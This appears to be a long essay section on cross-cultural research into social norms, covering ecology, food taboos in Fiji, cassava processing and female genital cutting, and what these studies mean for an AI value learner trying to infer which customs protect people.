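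In nearly every country, the worse people thought an act was, the more appropriate they found it to respond with an angry remark, gossip or avoidance. A learner can therefore use these responses to estimate how strongly people object. The responses are less useful for telling harmful acts from annoying ones. Using up a shared resource leaves less for others, while singing in the wrong place may only annoy them, but people mostly responded to the two in similar ways. Countries where people favoured gossip about the person who took too much also favoured gossip in general, with a correlation of 0.92. For angry remarks, the correlation was 0.79. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the general measure included the shared-resource scenario.

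The correlation for doing nothing was only 0.29. This may mean that the kind of offence affects whether people respond at all more than it affects which punishment they choose, but a single scenario about a shared resource is too little evidence to show that.

People in different countries preferred different punishments. Where people were more accepting of physical confrontation, they were also more accepting of avoidance and less accepting of gossip. People in richer countries tended to favour gossip. In 31 of the 57 countries, participants rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response on average, and in the other 26 they preferred an angry remark.

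A learner that judged the strength of a norm by how openly people object when it is broken would make systematic mistakes. In a country where people prefer gossip, a robot that offended its hosts might detect no reaction, because they would complain to each other after it left. A preference for gossip doesn't mean that a group can't uphold its norms. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* finds that people tend to cooperate more in societies that favour gossip over physical confrontation.

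### Cooperative morals in 60 societies

Ethnographies cover societies that online surveys of students miss. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used them to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The researchers searched the records of 60 societies, chosen to reduce non-independence between them, and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs. They then noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

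| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people approve |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

Of 962 such cases, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who may admire a man for stealing openly because it shows he isn't afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

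The low count for fairness doesn't mean that people in the other 51 societies disapprove of it. Ethnographers hadn't set out to record these seven values, and Curry and colleagues found more of them in societies with more paragraphs to code. They also excluded general praise for sharing, counting only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. Other coding rules made positive results easier to find. A mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval, although an ethnographer might use either phrase without saying what people thought of it. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns of wider problems with research based on coded ethnographies, including missing data, unrepresentative societies and outdated categories.

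Critics also object that morality covers more than cooperation. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, and suspects that people everywhere would condemn someone who walked up to a stranger and punched him. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* adds that the theory neglects disgust. A learner that recognised only the seven cooperative purposes would have trouble explaining why neighbours object to the Brahman widow eating fish, since their objection concerns her purity and her dead husband.

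If Curry and colleagues are right, a learner can expect people in a new country to approve of the same broad purposes, but it will still have to learn the local rules. Nearly all the societies recognised property, for example, but they differed over who could own what. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, but they did not measure how societies ranked the values. Their category of helping one's group includes following local conventions, so people can regard it as morally good to follow a rule whose content is arbitrary.

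Wide approval also doesn't prove that a practice makes people better off. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and cite earlier research in which people considered vengeance by kin groups legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. The threat of revenge may deter attacks, but it may also start feuds that kill people who had no part in the original quarrel. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare violence in places with and without a norm that permits revenge.

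## Comparisons of norms with the conditions societies live under

Many researchers have compared societies' customs with their *ecology*, meaning conditions such as disease, climate, food supply and outside threats. The way people make a living can also give a rule its purpose. Rice farmers who share an irrigation channel need a rule about whose field gets water first, but wheat farmers who rely on rain don't. A value learner that worked out the rule's purpose could avoid applying the rule in a village of such wheat farmers.

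### Rules that outlast their causes

Societies can keep a rule after the condition that produced it has gone. To tell an inherited rule from a response to present conditions, a learner needs to look at societies whose conditions have changed. The table gives invented percentages of societies that would have a protective rule under each explanation.

| When the society faced the hazard | If people respond to present conditions | If people inherit the rule |
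|---|---|---|
| In the past and today | 80% | 80% |
| Only in the past | 20% | 80% |
| Only today | 80% | 20% |
| Never | 20% | 20% |

The explanations make different predictions only where the hazard has appeared or disappeared. Climates and soils change slowly, so most societies belong in the first or last row, and a strong correlation between the rule and today's hazard fits both explanations. But if people inherit the rule, most societies that face the hazard only today lack a rule that would protect them. An AI system that took the missing rule as a sign that nobody there needs it would leave them exposed to the hazard.

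### Threat and strict norms

In their survey of 33 nations, Gelfand and her colleagues found that tight nations, where norms are strict, tend to be more crowded and to have fewer resources.

| Condition | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Rural population density in 2000 | 0.59 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Projected population growth | 0.40 |
| National population density in 2000 | 0.31 |
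| Share of land used for farming | −0.37 |

Tightness correlates more strongly with a country's population density in 1500 than with its density in 2000, which suggests that people inherited some of their strictness. However, tightness also correlates strongly with recent rural density, and its correlation with recent national density is weak enough to be due to chance.

Wilson and Calanchini (2026) list studies that found differences in tightness among the 50 American states, 31 Chinese provinces and 86 non-industrial societies. The non-industrial societies that faced more disease, war, hunger and population pressure tended to have stricter norms about matters such as marriage, sexuality and mourning.

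None of these correlations shows that a particular norm protects anyone. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, give two reasons why threats might strengthen even irrelevant norms. Frightened people may rely on norms as a safe guide to what to do, and strictness about unimportant rules may build a habit of following rules, including the important ones. The second reason resembles Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' case for silly rules. If it is right, a history of war might explain why a society is strict about funeral dress, even though the clothes protect nobody and another style would do as well.

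### When a new threat arrives

Andrighetto and colleagues used the pandemic to test whether norms respond to a present threat. They surveyed people in 43 countries between April and December 2019 and repeated the survey between March and July 2020, with 30,431 respondents in total. They asked about tightness, specific offences such as listening to headphones at a funeral, how people should respond to offenders, and when people should wash their hands. They expected all of these norms to become stronger.

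In a survey from the first months of the pandemic, only the norms about washing hands clearly became stricter. Tightness fell slightly, as did how often people punished offenders, and most other norms showed no reliable change. Because the survey covers such a short period, centuries of threat could still make a society tighter. The survey also has no comparison group, because the virus reached every country in it.

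A learner can get more from this kind of evidence than from a map of which countries have which norms. If one norm strengthens within months of a hazard's arrival while the others don't change, people probably connect that norm with the hazard. They could still be wrong that it helps, as the villagers who banned red flowers were, so the learner also needs medical evidence that washing prevents infection.

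### What "20% of cultural variation" means

*The Ecology-Culture Dataset* (Wormley, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) covers 220 countries and is designed for studying how ecology influences many features of culture at once. Its nine ecological variables are rainfall, temperature, GDP per capita, income inequality, deaths from accidents and violence, life expectancy, disease, population density and unemployment. It also has 72 cultural variables, including values, personality traits, tightness and corruption.

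*How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?* (2023) uses 66 of the cultural variables. Once similarities between neighbouring and related countries were accounted for, the nine ecological variables together explained an average of 16% of the variation between countries based on current conditions, and 20% based on averages over time. The averages over time begin no earlier than 1950, so the small difference is weak evidence about norms inherited from earlier centuries.

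These figures are averages, so they don't mean that a fifth of norms are responses to ecology, or that any given norm has a 20% chance of being one. The average would be 20% if conditions explained 20% of the variation in each of ten customs, or if they explained all of the variation in two customs and none in the other eight. The cultural variables are also broad indices that combine several measures, and the dataset leaves out single-item measures, so a rule such as taking off one's shoes at the door would not appear in it. A rule that every society has wouldn't add to the explained variation, even if it saved lives everywhere, because it doesn't vary.

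*Nearly 20% of the cultural differences between societies*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, points out that 20% is several times the 4% or 5% that a typical finding in social psychology explains. But many findings in social psychology concern differences between individuals, and national averages leave out the differences between people in the same country. In Gelfand's survey, nationality explained 13% of the variation between individuals, so if ecology explained a fifth of that, it would account for 2.6% of the total.

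Some of the causation may also run from culture to ecology. Wormley and colleagues count GDP, inequality and unemployment as ecology because they affect people's access to resources. But corruption, one of the cultural variables, can make a country poorer. To identify what a norm protects people from, a learner would do better to look at rainfall or disease separately.

The researchers tested more than 600 relationships between ecology and culture. If none of them were real, about 30 would still pass the usual 5% test of significance. One of the new findings is that norms are stronger in countries where disease has varied more over time. This idea is interesting, but it needs to be tested on separate data.

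Two countries with similar conditions can also have quite different cultures. Wormley and colleagues grouped 43 countries by ecology and again by their people's values. The match between the two groupings scored 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. South Korea and Spain had very similar ecologies by these measures but belonged to different cultural groups, so a robot that moved from one to the other could not assume that similar conditions had produced similar norms.

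### Neighbours and relatives

*Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) recounts Francis Galton's nineteenth-century warning that customs in different societies may be "duplicate copies of the same original". Neighbouring societies usually share customs and a climate, so almost any custom that clusters geographically will correlate with almost any condition that does too. For example, countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, because northern Europe has many of both.

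Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how serious this problem can be. They simulated 236 nations with two characteristics that did not affect each other, but made nearby nations resemble each other in both. An ordinary analysis should find a false link 5% of the time, but it found one 77% of the time when neighbours strongly resembled each other. The table gives the rate after several corrections.

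| Correction | False links found |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Latitude | More than 50% |
| Continent | 35% |
| A model of how similarity declines with distance | 23% |
| Average conditions within 2,000 km | 6% |

The last method, however, often misses real links of moderate strength. When the simulated nations instead resembled each other because of shared ancestry, the ordinary analysis found false links 36% of the time, and only models based on how closely the nations' languages are related solved the problem. A claim that researchers "controlled for" non-independence therefore means little unless the reader knows how they did it.

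Most studies make no such correction. Among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% contained any analysis that did. Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed 12 published correlations, six about economic development and six about values. With better corrections, half were compatible with no association. This doesn't refute the original papers, since the reanalysis covered only one simple result from each.

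Claessens and colleagues found that ancestry explained a substantial part of the differences in tightness between countries, though geographical distance did not. Because related nations are similar in tightness, the 33 nations in Gelfand's survey provide less evidence than 33 independent cases would. Among 33 unrelated nations, a correlation as strong as the 0.52 between tightness and food deprivation would arise by chance about once in 500 times. If the surveyed nations provided only as much evidence as ten independent cases, such a correlation would arise by chance about once in eight times.

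### Parasites, birds and latitude

Researchers have used disease more often than any other hazard to explain social norms. According to one theory, people develop some resistance to local parasites but not to those that strangers carry, so groups with many parasites benefit from conformity and wariness of outsiders. In *Parasites and politics*, Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) tested the evidence for this theory with data from 50 countries. They first reproduced the published correlations. Seven of the eight characteristics they examined, including traditionalism, religiosity, authoritarianism and a lack of democracy, correlated with parasites.

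They then allowed for distance between countries and for how closely related the countries' main languages are. The estimated effect of past disease on democracy shrank by 93%, and its effect on authoritarianism by about half, which left neither distinguishable from zero. The effect on traditionalism barely changed. Present-day disease was still associated with less democracy, but only because both were associated with traditionalism.

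Three characteristics remained: traditionalism, religiosity and collectivism, which here means loyalty and conformity to one's group. But the number of bird and mammal species in a country predicted traditionalism better than parasites did, and predicted collectivism about as well. Latitude predicted religiosity better than parasites did. Birds, mammals, parasites and many other things are more varied near the equator, so a correlation with one of them can't show which, if any, affects culture.

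These results don't rule out an effect of parasites, as Bromham and colleagues acknowledge. If disease shapes customs and is worse near the equator, latitude will predict customs too. It might even predict them better than disease records do, because latitude can be measured more accurately. The same applies to birds, which may be easier to count accurately than parasites. But until researchers can separate these explanations, a learner has no good reason to prefer the one based on parasites.

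Comparisons of countries can also mislead a learner about individuals. *What Can Cross-cultural Correlations Teach Us About Human Nature?*, by Pollet, Tybur and colleagues, describes research on whether people at risk of infection avoid company. Across nations, the correlation between parasites and average extraversion was −0.59. Across individuals, the correlation between extraversion and how easily people thought they caught infections was only −0.06. So even if greetings involve less touching in countries with more disease, the people who touch least in any one country may not do so to avoid infection.

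### Do spices protect people from infection?

People in hot countries tend to eat spicier food. Some spices kill microbes, and food spoils faster in the heat, so researchers suggested that spicy cooking spread because it prevented illness. Bromham, Skeels and colleagues tested this explanation in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries* (2021). They used more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines, containing 93 spices in total, according to Australian National University's *Spicy perfection isn’t to prevent infection*.

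Similarities between neighbouring and related cuisines accounted for more than half of the variation in how many spices people use. Once the researchers allowed for these similarities, neither temperature nor parasites was associated with spice use. Rates of foodborne illness and childhood diarrhoea were, but this does not clearly support the theory, because people in poorer countries use more spices and also have worse health in many ways. GDP per capita predicted spice use better than foodborne illness did, and even deaths in traffic accidents correlated strongly with spice use.

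If people season their food to kill microbes, cuisines in places with more parasites should also use more of other ingredients that kill microbes, such as vinegar and alcohol. Bromham and Yaxley report that they don't. A later paper, *No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism*, tests a different health benefit and reports that spice use in 36 countries was unrelated to rates of almost all gastrointestinal cancers.

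The main objection is that the number of spices in a recipe is a poor measure of protection. A large amount of chilli might kill more microbes than a pinch each of six other spices. The illness figures may also have missed some kinds of infection. Bromham and Yaxley accept that either problem could have hidden a real effect. They say the theory is reasonable but these data don't support it.

Spices could slow the growth of bacteria in a stew even if infection had nothing to do with why people in hot countries started using them. The comparison of cuisines gives a cooking robot that moves to a cooler country no health reason to keep adding spices. But someone would have to test the food to show that a family without a refrigerator could safely leave them out.

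### People assigned to rice or wheat

Comparisons between countries would be much more convincing if researchers could assign people to live under different conditions. The Chinese government came close to doing this in the 1950s, when it founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia, on land that hardly anyone had farmed before. The two farms have nearly the same temperature and rainfall, but one lies low enough beside the Yellow River to grow rice in flooded fields. The other is mostly 50 to 100 metres above the river, so its farmers grow wheat and other dry crops.

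Growing rice in flooded fields takes about twice as much labour as growing wheat, and farmers have to share irrigation. The theory is that rice farmers come to depend on each other and so become more collectivistic. In most of China, history could instead explain why rice and wheat farmers differ, or people who like working together might have chosen to grow rice. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) covers farms where officials assigned veterans, ordinary citizens and young people from the cities to grow rice or wheat with little regard for their background. The study tested 234 of the farmers, most of whom had grown up there. Only one came from a province that mainly grows rice.

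The farmers did three tasks:

- They imagined business deals in which a friend or a stranger was honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured the friend by about $24 more than wheat farmers did, mostly because they punished the dishonest stranger more harshly.
- They drew circles for themselves and their relatives. Wheat farmers drew themselves larger by comparison. When the farmers drew friends instead of relatives, the difference was too small to rule out chance.
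- They chose which two of three things belong together, such as a rabbit with a carrot, which it eats, or with a cat, which is also an animal. Rice farmers made more pairs of the first kind, but only after Talhelm and Dong accounted for differences such as age and the mother's education.

The differences were small, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 in the main comparisons, so the type of farm explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between farmers. The gap on the pairing task was 28% as large as the gap between northern and southern China. Talhelm and Dong suggest that institutions that developed around rice in southern China over many generations, such as family clans, add to the effect there.

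The study avoids many of the problems with comparing nations, but it has its own weaknesses. Talhelm and Dong didn't register their analysis in advance, and they recruited volunteers through the farms' managers. A more basic problem is that they compared only one farm of each kind. If an early leader of the rice farm had insisted on loyalty among friends, and people had passed this on to their children, the results might look the same. The 234 farmers are therefore closer to two observations than to 234 for estimating the effect of growing rice.

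Talhelm and Dong reduce this worry by showing that the farms belonged to the same state organisation and introduced major reforms within months of each other. The differences also match those that earlier researchers found between rice and wheat regions elsewhere in China. When Talhelm's team returned a year later, rice farmers reported comparing themselves with others more than wheat farmers did, as people in rice regions do. This is only a partial replication, because it used a new measure on the same pair of farms.

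The farms also provide some evidence on whether people respond to present conditions or past ones. Since 2000, water shortages have forced the rice farm to move about a third of its farmers to dry crops each year, in rotation. Talhelm and Dong found no sign that farmers who had grown less rice that season were less collectivistic. They conclude that the whole community shares the culture, regardless of who has farmed rice recently. This is plausible, since earlier studies found similar differences among students and Starbucks customers who had never farmed. But the estimates from the farm are imprecise. On the task about friends and strangers, for example, they don't rule out an effect of recent rice farming almost as large as the difference between the two farms.

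A learner moving from the rice farm to the wheat farm should therefore expect people to treat friends and strangers slightly differently, but it could not conclude that favouring friends helps people grow rice. Talhelm and Dong measured loyalty and ways of thinking, not the rules about water and shared labour that supposedly produced them. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* describes evidence that societies with a history of rice farming have tighter norms, but this evidence again concerns strictness in general.

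### Testing the explanation locally

A correlation between a norm and a condition suggests what the norm might be for. Suppose a robot's designers find that people take off their shoes indoors mainly in countries with muddy streets. The rule could be about keeping floors clean or about showing respect for the home, and the designers start by giving each explanation a 50% probability. After they correct for similarities between related and neighbouring countries, the pattern is weak and raises the probability of the clean-floor explanation to only 60%.

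The robot could then look for situations in its new town where the two explanations make different predictions. If the rule is about clean floors, families on paved streets should be less strict than those on muddy ones, and everyone should be less strict in the dry season. Hosts should also let a guest wear new shoes that have never touched the street. Suppose that 70% of hosts would allow this if they cared about the floor, but only 20% if they cared about respect. If the robot's host allows it, the probability that this family's rule is about the floor rises to

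0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 84%.

If the host refuses, it falls to 36%. The robot learns more about this household from either answer than it did from the comparison between countries. Asking the next ten families on the street would add less than ten times as much information, because neighbours within a town copy each other too.

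## Field studies of what particular norms do

To find out whether a rule works, researchers have to measure what happens to people who follow it and, if possible, to people who don't. They have done this for some food taboos in Fiji, the processing of a poisonous root crop, and female genital cutting.

### Fish that pregnant women avoid in Fiji

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women who are pregnant or breastfeeding don't eat certain sea creatures. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied these taboos in three villages where reef fish are the main source of protein. The hazard there is ciguatera, a fish poisoning caused by toxins from a microscopic reef organism. The toxins build up along the food chain and can reach dangerous levels in large predatory fish. They cause diarrhoea, joint pain and burning sensations on the skin, and some symptoms last about a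 month. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once.

The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods. During pregnancy, nearly all avoided moray eel, barracuda and rock cod, the most toxic animals on the list. The table gives the percentage who reported a taboo on each of several other foods.

| Food | During pregnancy | While breastfeeding |
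|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle | 90% | 30% |
| Shark | 87% | 52% |
| Octopus | 37% | 13% |
| Porcupine fish | 20% | 7% |
| Freshwater eel | 19% | 5% |

Sharks and turtles are less toxic than the first three. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women drop these taboos first because breastfeeding makes them hungrier, but they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the data.

To estimate how much the taboos protect women, the researchers asked 75 mothers about 269 pregnancies and every case of fish poisoning they could remember. The chance of poisoning was 7.0% a year when a woman was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. Many women avoid fish altogether in the first trimester because the smell disgusts them, so the taboos matter more in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, when the rate was 4.8%. Compared with the 7.0% baseline, the risk was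 about 30% lower in late pregnancy and 60% lower during breastfeeding.

These women spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos explained the whole difference in risk, they would prevent

2.7 × (0.070 − 0.043) + 4.7 × (0.070 − 0.027) ≈ 0.28

poisonings per woman, or roughly one for every four women.

The taboos may not fully explain why women were poisoned less often during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Almost every woman kept the taboos, so the researchers couldn't compare them with women who didn't, and something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding might lower the risk. A smaller appetite for fish is an unlikely explanation during breastfeeding, when women had the lowest rate of poisoning even though they said they craved fish. The study counted poisonings among mothers but not illnesses among their babies, so the benefit to babies is an inference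 from medical research.

### What the women say when asked why

In the supplement to the study, *Adaptive Taboos*, Henrich and Henrich describe what women thought would happen to the baby of a mother who broke a taboo. Most expected the baby's health to suffer, but they disagreed about how. Some said shark would give the baby rough skin and moray eel would give it smelly joints. Many didn't know, and a few said nothing would happen. Most had learned the taboos from their mothers, and only 4% mentioned learning anything from experience. They expected people to be angry with a woman who ate the forbidden fish and to scold her, but nothing worse.

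The women know about the danger. They call moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper "poison fish", and everyone in the villages has heard of the illness. They also avoid sharks and turtles, but don't count them as poison fish. A value learner that asked about the taboos could discover that they are related to the baby's health, but not whether they protect it.

Some of the women also avoided safe foods. Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but islanders see them as similar to moray eels, and women who had heard conflicting advice may have extended the moray taboo to them. In these villages, the taboos that nearly everyone shared were the protective ones. A learner can't assume the same elsewhere, because a harmful norm can be about as widely shared. More than 87% of the mothers reported each of the main fish taboos, and according to *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital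 mutilation*, about 87% of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 have undergone genital cutting.

Pregnancy taboos in other places can do harm. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites research from Asia and Africa in which women gave up milk, eggs, fruit and nuts, and describes evidence that such taboos contribute to undernutrition. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, some women blamed children's ringworm and weak immune systems on fish, potatoes or peaches the mothers had eaten while pregnant. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* notes that nobody has established this link.

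People give much the same reasons for harmful taboos as for useful ones. In rural Cambodia, women gave their own health as the reason for avoiding 69% of the foods they restricted around childbirth, the baby's health for 21% and tradition for only 4%, according to *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*. The Fijian taboos probably help because they exclude a few dangerous species and leave women plenty of other fish. An AI system that learned to respect pregnancy taboos in Fiji could leave a mother malnourished if it then planned meals for a family that forbids eggs and milk.

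### Waiting for manioc to become safe

Bitter manioc, also called cassava, contains compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon grow mostly toxic varieties, although safer ones are available. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, attribute this preference to higher yields and find that women choose a variety mainly by what they plan to make from it. The women spend about a quarter of their day removing the poison.

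The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who also led the Fijian study, used manioc to argue that people copy traditions without understanding them. The Tukanoans boil manioc, which removes the bitterness and most of the cyanide, and then leave it for a few days, which removes the rest. If they skipped the wait, the remaining cyanide would cause harm so slowly that nobody could easily connect the harm to the manioc. Henrich concluded that people keep this step out of faith in what their ancestors did.

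Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, offer a simpler explanation. Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, told them that the wait makes the bread more like sourdough and improves its texture, and that Tukanoans prefer it that way. Mercier and Morin accept that people might have acquired this taste because they always made bread like this, so they suggest giving both kinds to people from other cultures.

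Whichever explanation is right, a cooking robot that learned the wait was for flavour might skip it for a family that likes milder bread, leaving cyanide in their food.

People in Africa who shorten the processing of cassava risk konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses the legs. Banea, Poulter and Rosling (1992) compared two neighbouring regions of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the region with konzo, women in a hurry to sell their cassava soaked it for only one night, while women in the region without konzo kept strictly to four. In *Konzo*, Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) write that researchers had reported 6,788 cases by 2009, which they consider a large underestimate.

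Hunger could account for part of the difference between places, because families often take shortcuts in preparing cassava when food is scarce, and konzo affects people whose diet lacks protein. Nzwalo and Cliff warn that the evidence linking cyanide to konzo comes mainly from comparisons of communities. But the harm may also extend beyond konzo. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that even children without paralysis in affected regions do worse on cognitive tests. Their parents would find this much harder than paralysis to trace to a shorter soak.

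### Female genital cutting as a marriage convention

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring a girl's external genitals for no medical reason. In infibulation, the most severe form, the cutter also closes most of the vaginal opening. Mothers who love their daughters arrange it even though it can cause bleeding, infection, infertility and dangerous childbirth, and some girls die.

Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains this with the theory of conventions. He proposes that infibulation and Chinese footbinding both began in very unequal societies, where powerful men had many wives and concubines and wanted to be sure the children were theirs. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upwards copied the practice, and families below copied them. Eventually, people at every level expected it of a bride, and a family that stopped alone risked its daughter's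 chance of marriage.

An invented example shows how this could trap everyone. The numbers are a family's payoffs, which depend on what other families want in a bride.

| | Others want an uncut bride | Others want a cut bride |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves daughter uncut** | 2 | 0 |
| **Has daughter cut** | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction *p* of the other families want uncut brides, the expected payoff is 2*p* for leaving a daughter uncut and 1 − *p* for having her cut. Families will cut their daughters whenever *p* is below one third, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. If a health campaign raised the value of an uncut marriage from 2 to 3, this threshold would fall to one quarter.

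Mackie thought families could escape by pledging together in public. Chinese reformers had formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919. The anthropologist Hill Gates disputed this explanation. Hardly any of the women she surveyed had heard the reformers' message, and she argued that footbinding declined because factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replied that the reformers may have influenced villagers indirectly.

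Mackie's most striking evidence on genital cutting is a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. People in the trap Mackie describes would answer this way, but so would people who feared ridicule or a quarrel with their relatives.

If Mackie is right, female genital cutting is a convention in Lewis's sense, but it is also a welfare-relevant norm because it injures people. A value learner that discovered only that families practice cutting because other families do might group it with greetings and driving on the left, and conclude that it should follow the local custom.

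### Tests in Sudan and Senegambia

Mackie's model predicts that communities below the tipping point will move towards universal cutting and those above it towards none, so researchers should find few in between.

*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there often decorate a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, so the researchers could estimate cutting rates from the henna on the feet of girls starting school. The rates varied smoothly from one community to another, with no sign of a tipping point. Families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who didn't.

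A more complicated version of the model could fit this result. If some families fear for their daughters' health more than others, families will have different tipping points, and a community can settle at an intermediate rate. The model could also allow for marriage outside the village. But such a model no longer predicts that a pledge by a modest number of families will end the practice suddenly. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* also doubts that Mackie's account fits the Arsi Oromo community it describes, since the simple model can't easily explain persistent intermediate rates.

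Cutting may also depend on expectations that have little to do with marriage. Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, surveyed 1,220 women in Senegal and The Gambia and conducted 300 in-depth interviews. They found that cutting was usually related to marriage only indirectly, through concern about virginity, and mattered more for acceptance by other women. A girl who had been cut showed respect for her elders and could join their support networks, while the older women gained power and prestige. Shell-Duncan and colleagues agree with Mackie that families' decisions depend on each other, but conclude that programmes should work with networks of women across generations.

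In a later chapter, Mackie reported that villagers in Senegal had come up with a public pledge to abandon cutting without having heard of his theory, and that the pledge had succeeded in the village of Malicounda. United Nations agencies then promoted public declarations elsewhere, with mixed success, according to the Ethiopian study. A declaration shows that people are willing to renounce cutting in public, but not that they have stopped.

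For *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting* (2016), Vogt and colleagues made entertaining films in Sudan in which members of an extended family argue about whether to continue the practice. In two experiments, the films improved viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls, and one film's effect was relatively lasting. The researchers measured attitudes, so the experiments don't show whether fewer girls were cut.

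The films drew on an existing disagreement. About 52% of Sudanese women think female genital cutting should stop. A system that learned from what families in Sudan do would infer strong support for the practice and miss this division, which it would find if it asked the women in private.

### Do lasting customs usually serve a purpose?

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that a society can survive for centuries with customs that damage its members' health, because it only has to do well enough to continue. He criticised other anthropologists for assuming that a strange or cruel custom must have some hidden benefit. His argument also counts against a lesson that some readers have drawn from Henrich's work on manioc, that it is risky to abandon old traditions even when nobody can explain them.

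Genital cutting supports Edgerton's view, and the models in which punishment can sustain any rule help explain how such customs last. But listing harmful customs doesn't show how common they are. Nobody has measured the effects of a random sample of the world's norms, so a learner can't calculate the probability that an unexplained custom is useful. Researchers are also more likely to study a norm if they already suspect it does something remarkable.

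In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (2022), the anthropologist Manvir Singh offers an account that fits both kinds of custom. He argues that people keep and pass on practices that seem to help them achieve their goals. Over time, this produces effective tools, but also magic and rituals that only appear to work. A custom is therefore more likely to be useful if people can observe its results. Tukanoans, for example, can taste whether manioc is still bitter but not whether it contains a small residue of cyanide.

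There is some evidence that people are less likely to adopt a protective practice when they can't see what it prevents. Wetting cassava flour before cooking, a newer way of treating it, lowers its cyanide content. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 68% to 94% of households adopted the method in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where new cases of konzo appear every year. In two Mozambican villages with normal rainfall and few or no new cases, only 30% to 40% of households adopted it, and in a third village even fewer did.

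The Fijian taboos are harder to explain this way. About 68% of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but they mostly repeated the same few stories and had none about most of the forbidden species. Singh could reply that these stories are enough to make the taboos seem useful. If so, people can believe a custom is useful on very little evidence, and a learner can infer little from their belief.

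Some beliefs also seem too dangerous to test. Mackie describes groups in Nigeria who believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. A mother who believed this would not risk her child's life to test it, so the belief could last indefinitely. He calls this a belief trap. The Fijian women are in a similar position, except that their belief is roughly correct.

### Questions to ask about a norm

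A learner can make progress by asking who benefits from a norm and who is burdened by it. In Fiji, a woman gives up animals that make up at least 17% of the villages' spear-fishing catch by weight, but she and her baby are less likely to be poisoned. With genital cutting, a girl is injured, while her family and older women gain standing. *Food taboos* describes peoples in Papua New Guinea who forbid menstruating women to eat fresh meat, and notes that some taboos there seem to reserve food for one part of society. A system that averaged everyone's approval of such rules would miss how the benefits and burdens are divided, especially if the people burdened are children or are afraid to object.

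The learner can also look for places where people have stopped following the norm. *Unravelling taboos and cultural beliefs associated with hidden hunger* reports that, according to elderly women in Uganda, women used to avoid chicken and mudfish but now eat them. If their health didn't suffer, the taboos probably weren't protecting them, although medical care and diets may have changed at the same time. Fiji may eventually provide a better test. In one of the three villages, about three quarters of adults work at a luxury hotel, and Henrich and Henrich suggest that the taboos there may weaken over the next few generations. If poisoning then became more common among pregnant women in that village but not in the other two, the evidence that the taboos prevent poisoning would be much stronger.

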